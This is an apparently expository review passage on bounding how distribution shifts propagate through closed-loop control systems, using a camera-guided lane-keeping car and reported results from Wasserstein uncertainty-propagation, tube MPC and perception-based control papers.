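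Feedback also changes which images the network receives. Suppose the car always held the centre of the lane in testing, and a slight brightening now makes it run 0.2 m to one side. The lane markings then appear in different places, so the new images are far outside the maximum-norm ball of radius 0.02 that covers the brightening alone. The engineer therefore has to define the external shift by comparing images taken from the same position, and let the recursion account for changes in position.

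Dean and colleagues point out that the same problem arises when engineers collect images with one controller and use them to design another. The new controller visits different states, so a statistical guarantee based on the old images must allow for the shift.

### The recursion over time

Pair each test run with a run in use that has the same noise. Suppose the brightening changes the reading by at most 0.1 m at any given offset, which is the bound for a shift of 0.02 and a network constant of 5 metres per unit. The steering then moves the car by up to an additional 0.02 m per step. If r_t is the Wasserstein radius for the car's offset after t steps, then

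r_{t+1} = L · r_t + η, with η = 0.02 m.

Repeating this t times gives, for L ≠ 1,

r_t = L^t · r₀ + η · (1 − L^t)/(1 − L).

For L below 1, the effect of the initial radius r₀ dies out and r_t approaches η/(1 − L). For L = 1, the radius grows by η at every step. With r₀ = 0, the lane example gives:

| Constant of the error, S | Constant of the loop, L | Radius after 10 steps | Radius after 50 steps | Limit |
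|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.13 m | 0.20 m | 0.2 m |
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 m | 1.0 m | none |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.32 m | 23 m | none |

The limit is 0.2 m because the car settles where the reading is zero. If the brightening adds 0.1 m to every reading, and the reading changes by half a metre per metre of offset, the reading is zero when the car is 0.2 m off centre.

Steering harder does not lower this limit. If the car moves back by a fraction k of the reading, L is 1 − 0.5k and η is 0.1k, so the limit is 0.2 m for every k up to 1. A larger k only speeds up convergence to it. Beyond k = 1 the car overcorrects, and at k = 1.5, L is 1.25.

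The bound of 0.1 m has to hold at every offset the car can reach. An average over the test positions is not enough, because the shift could move the car to places where the network is much more sensitive to brightness.

### Fifty steps without an imposed shift

Figueiredo and colleagues use such a recursion to predict the distribution of a system's state over many steps. They replace the distribution with a finite set of weighted points before each step, which moves its mass by at most ε. This error arises before the map acts, so with a Lipschitz bound the recursion is θ_{t+1} = L(θ_t + ε), where θ_t is the radius after t steps. Setting θ_{t+1} equal to θ_t gives the limit

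Lε/(1 − L).

The limit is ε for L = 0.5, 9ε for L = 0.9 and 99ε for L = 0.99. In their theorem, L must be a Lipschitz constant for the state and noise jointly, because the method replaces both with points. They also apply the recursion with their own one-step bound instead of the Lipschitz bound.

Their experiment compares the two versions for W_2 on three systems with known initial and noise distributions. One is a three-dimensional neural-network layer that the state passes through repeatedly. The others are a noisy version of Mountain Car and a linear model of four connected water tanks. They used 100 points per step and estimated the actual distance from 500,000 simulated samples:

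| System | Quantity | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network layer | Bound from the global constant | 0.202 | 0.310 | 0.345 | 0.356 |
| Network layer | Refined bound | 0.121 | 0.156 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Network layer | Sampled distance | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Mountain Car | Bound from the global constant | 0.063 | 2.94 | 99.0 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Mountain Car | Refined bound | 0.055 | 1.44 | 3.00 | 3.18 |
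| Mountain Car | Sampled distance | 0.026 | 0.041 | 0.076 | 0.068 |
| Water tanks | Both bounds | 0.152 | 0.475 | 0.517 | 0.479 |
| Water tanks | Sampled distance | 0.082 | 0.064 | 0.077 | 0.077 |

These distances measure the error from approximating a known distribution with points. They do not show how the systems respond to an imposed distribution shift, although such a shift would pass through the same recursion.

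The network layer and the tanks are contractions, so even the global constant gives a finite limit. For the network layer, that limit is about 36 times the sampled distance, while the refined bound is 16 times. For the tanks, the two bounds are equal because the system is linear.

For Mountain Car, the bound from the global constant roughly doubles at every step. Even with the map's true constant, which is only about 1.63, the bound would reach billions by step 50. The refined bound levels off because the dynamics are bounded. Before adding noise, the map limits each state variable to a range from about −0.5 to 1.2, so no two of these limited states are more than about 2.4 apart. The refined bound is vacuous from step 7 onwards because it exceeds this distance, even after allowing for the small error from approximating the noise. The sampled distance never exceeds 0.08.

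The bound levels off only if the state itself stays in a bounded region. The lane network's readings lie between −1.75 and 1.75 m, but limiting them is not enough, because each steering correction adds to the car's previous position and the errors can accumulate.

### A new shift at every step

A method for imposed shifts comes from Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti (2025), in *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise*. The initial distribution can lie anywhere in a ball around a nominal one, and so can the noise distribution, with radius θ_ω. The centre of each later ball is a mixture of normal distributions. One step works as follows:

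1. Replace the current centre with finitely many weighted points, which moves its mass by at most ε.
2. Apply the map f to each point.
3. If there are too many points, merge nearby ones and record how far this moves the distribution.
4. Replace each remaining point with a copy of the nominal noise distribution, shifted to that point. The result is the next centre.
5. Bound how far the old radius and the error from step 1 can move the output distribution, then add θ_ω.

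The earlier method needed a point for every combination of a state and a noise value. This one leaves the noise as a continuous distribution, so it needs far fewer points. If f is a contraction and the method merges no points, the radius has a limit of at most

θ_ω/(1 − L) + Lε/(1 − L).

More points can make the second term as small as desired. The first term remains because the noise adds new uncertainty at every step.

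The printed algorithm adds the distance from step 3 to the old radius before multiplying by the Lipschitz constant. This is a mistake because the merging happens after f, and it makes the radius too small when f is a contraction. The algorithm should multiply the old radius by the Lipschitz constant first, then add the full distance.

Adams and colleagues report radii after 20 steps for the water tanks and for a neural network that imitates a swinging pendulum:

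| Initial radius | Noise radius at each step | Water tanks | Pendulum network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.358 | 0.423 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.358 | 0.531 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.748 | 2.488 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.748 | 2.596 |

For the tanks, the initial radius makes no visible difference because the system multiplies it by about 0.75 at every step. For the pendulum, the figures imply a factor of about 1.004, so the initial radius hardly changes in 20 steps, but the noise radii add up almost in full. Adams and colleagues attribute this growth to loose bounds on the network. In the first row, about 0.35 of the tank radius and 0.40 of the pendulum radius come from approximation errors rather than from the imposed shifts.

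The pendulum network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons and represents the system's motion. It does not process images.

In a third system, Double Spiral, a switch in the loop removes the guarantee on the radii. Each step shrinks the state by a factor of 0.8 and rotates it by 22.5 degrees, in one direction on the left half of the plane and in the other on the right. Two points on either side of the dividing line, half a unit from the origin, land about 0.31 apart however close together they start, so the map has no finite Lipschitz constant. The reported radii match a constant of 0.8 and are therefore not guaranteed.

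### Stable loops with a constant above 1

With several state variables, a loop can be stable even if its one-step constant is above 1. Suppose the state consists of the car's offset and its sideways speed, and a control input u changes them in one step to

offset + speed + 0.5u and speed + u.

Without control, the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of this map is 1.62. The feedback law u = −0.4 · offset − speed lowers it to 1.005, so the radius still grows slowly when computed one step at a time. But the constant for two steps together is 0.70, so the radius shrinks quickly if the engineer applies the recursion to two steps at a time. Another option is to measure distance in a norm adapted to the loop, which can lower the one-step constant to 0.45.

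The controller therefore helps determine the radius. In *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026), which uses a W_1 ball to compare training with deployment, the Lipschitz constant likewise depends on the choice of controller. *Capture, Propagate, and Control Distributional Uncertainty* splits a linear system's control input into two parts. The feedback gain, which multiplies the state, determines the size and shape of the ambiguity set. The feedforward term, which the planner chooses in advance, only moves the set's centre. Planning a path farther from the edge of the road can therefore add clearance, but it cannot reduce the uncertainty.

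That paper propagates a ball of whole noise sequences exactly, but this does not always give the smallest radius, because the ball's W_2 radius grows with the square root of the number of steps. For a scalar loop with L = 0.9 and a noise shift of η at each step, the ball's exact image after 100 steps has radius 22.9η, while the simple recursion gives 10η. The ball includes sequences in which most of the shift falls on the last few steps, although no single step can shift by more than η.

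### Wasserstein tube control

Model predictive control (MPC) plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again from the new state. Aolaritei, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein Tube MPC with Exact Uncertainty Propagation*, combine it with ambiguity sets for linear systems. They write the state as z + e, where z follows the plan without noise and e is the deviation. A fixed stabilizing gain K acts on the deviation, so

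e_{t+1} = (A + BK) · e_t + w_t,

where A describes how the system moves without control and B how it responds to control inputs. The plan does not appear in this equation. The ambiguity sets for e at successive steps form a tube, whose size and shape the engineer can calculate in advance. The planner then moves the tube's centre so that the constraints hold for every distribution in it.

The constraint limits the average over the worst share γ of outcomes, which also keeps the probability of a violation at each step at or below γ. The radius ε controls how conservative the planner is. At ε = 0, the planner relies entirely on the recorded noise samples. When ε is as large as the tube, it guards against every possible noise value, as conventional robust tube MPC does.

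Aolaritei and colleagues tested the method on the offset-and-speed system above, with each noise component between −0.15 and 0.15 and γ = 0.2. They varied ε from 0 to 1 and the number of recorded noise sequences from 10 to 50. Raising ε reduced violations more than adding sequences did, and did not make the planning problem harder to solve. Over 15 closed-loop steps, robust tube MPC had no violations but a higher control cost.

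The probability limit applies to each step separately. With γ = 0.2, a different fifth of the runs could violate the constraint at each of five steps, so every run could fail at some point. The planner also needs tighter constraints to guarantee that it can always find another plan after the first. Aolaritei and colleagues prove that their tightened version does this, but their experiments used the version without this guarantee.

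The controller in these experiments measures the state exactly. In a car that steers by camera, the network would add error at every step, and that error would depend on where the car is.

Adaptive control can also limit the radius. Hakobyan and colleagues use an inner controller that compensates for model errors and keeps the true state distribution within a known Wasserstein distance of the planned one. Their safety guarantee ends if the planner fails to find a solution at some step. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Adaptive Covariance Steering* (2025) uses a similar controller to keep the distributions within uniform ambiguity sets around those of a high-level planner.

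### When errors grow with distance from the training data

A perception network usually becomes less accurate as the car moves away from the states in its training data. A larger error can push the car farther away, which makes the next error larger still. Dean and colleagues derive a condition under which this process stops.

Let d be the largest distance between the car's state and the training states it is meant to follow, and let E be the largest perception error. The network's error on the training images is at most R₀ and rises by at most S per unit of distance, within a radius ρ. Therefore

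E ≤ R₀ + S · d.

Let D be the largest distance from the training states with perfect readings, and let G be the largest deviation that reading errors of at most 1 can cause. Then

d ≤ D + G · E.

Combining the two inequalities gives, if S · G < 1,

E ≤ (R₀ + S · D)/(1 − S · G) and d ≤ (D + G · R₀)/(1 − S · G).

The guarantee holds if this bound on d is at most ρ. It may seem circular to assume that the car stays within ρ in order to prove it. But each state depends only on earlier errors, so the argument can proceed one step at a time. (The paper prints the bound on E with D in place of S · D, which makes the bound too small if S is above 1.)

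G is 1 for the car that moves back by a fifth of the reading, because a constant reading error of 0.1 m eventually displaces the car by 0.1 m. The condition S · G < 1 then becomes S < 1, the same condition that made the loop a contraction. With S = 0.5, R₀ = 0.05 m and D = 0.3 m, the perception error is at most 0.4 m and the car stays within 0.7 m of its training states.

Dean and colleagues also prove that no weaker condition is enough for a certain class of systems. In the lane example, an error of e(s) = −s has S = 1 and cancels the offset, so the reading is always zero and the car never steers back.

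They estimate S by sampling images around each training state and taking the steepest change in the error. The number of samples depends on the dimension of the state, not on the number of pixels. If the spacing is a tenth of the radius, each training state needs about 100 samples in two dimensions and 10,000 in four. The estimate is only a lower bound on S, as it would be with a gradient search. Turning it into an upper bound requires an assumption about how fast the error can change between samples.

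The experiments used simple generated images of a moving white circle and dashboard images from the driving simulator CARLA. For the circle, perception was a linear map. The CARLA experiments tested visual odometry, which matches each image to a database of 200 images with known positions, and a small convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images. The simulated vehicle had known linear dynamics and followed a fixed, repeating path.

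Over 200 runs for each perception method, controllers designed with the condition kept the system near the training data. Two standard optimal controllers drove the system away from the data until perception failed. Visual odometry may not satisfy the smoothness assumption, since its image matching can fail abruptly, but the controller kept the system in a region where this did not happen.

*Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) similarly assumes an error bound that holds only while the measured part of the state stays within a set radius, so the controller has to keep it there. The planned path, the car's response to changes in that path and its response to perception errors must together fit within this radius.

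These guarantees assume that the scene looks the same to the camera in training and in use. If a slight brightening changes each reading by up to b, we can replace R₀ with R₀ + b. With b = 0.1 m, the bound on the perception error rises from 0.4 to 0.6 m and the bound on the distance from 0.7 to 0.9 m. The loop doubles the effect of the shift because 1/(1 − S · G) = 2. We could get b from a pixel-space Lipschitz bound on the network.

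This step works for a W_∞ shift, where no image moves too far. With a Wasserstein shift of finite order, a few runs could leave the region where S is valid, and nothing then guarantees that they return. If up to 0.1% of the runs can leave at each step, the bound on the share that has left reaches 100% after 1,000 steps, which is about 33 seconds of driving at 30 steps a second.

### Loops with image networks

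A brief search found no published test that propagates a Wasserstein ball through a closed loop with a real image network. Dean et al. used camera-like images in a loop, but their bounds concern worst-case errors. Figueiredo et al. and Adams et al. propagated Wasserstein balls over many steps, but without a camera.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) comes closest to including the camera. It replaces the camera with a trained decoder, a network that generates an image from the physical state. A verifier can then compute a tube that contains every trajectory of the loop from a given set of initial states. In four benchmarks, the decoder's trajectories were 1.2 to 50 times closer to those of the real loop than an earlier image generator's were, and the tubes were 2 to 637 times smaller. However, the guarantee applies only to the loop with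 the decoder, and the paper measures the difference from the real camera only empirically.

The recursion gives conditions for extending such a guarantee to the real loop. Suppose replacing the decoder with the camera changes the next state by at most m, and the decoder loop has a constant L below 1. If the two loops start in the same state, they stay within m/(1 − L) of each other. For m = 0.01 metres and L = 0.9, this distance is 0.1 metres. The bound m must hold in every state the real car can reach, but the decoder may perform worse in scenes with cluttered backgrounds or large changes in lighting.
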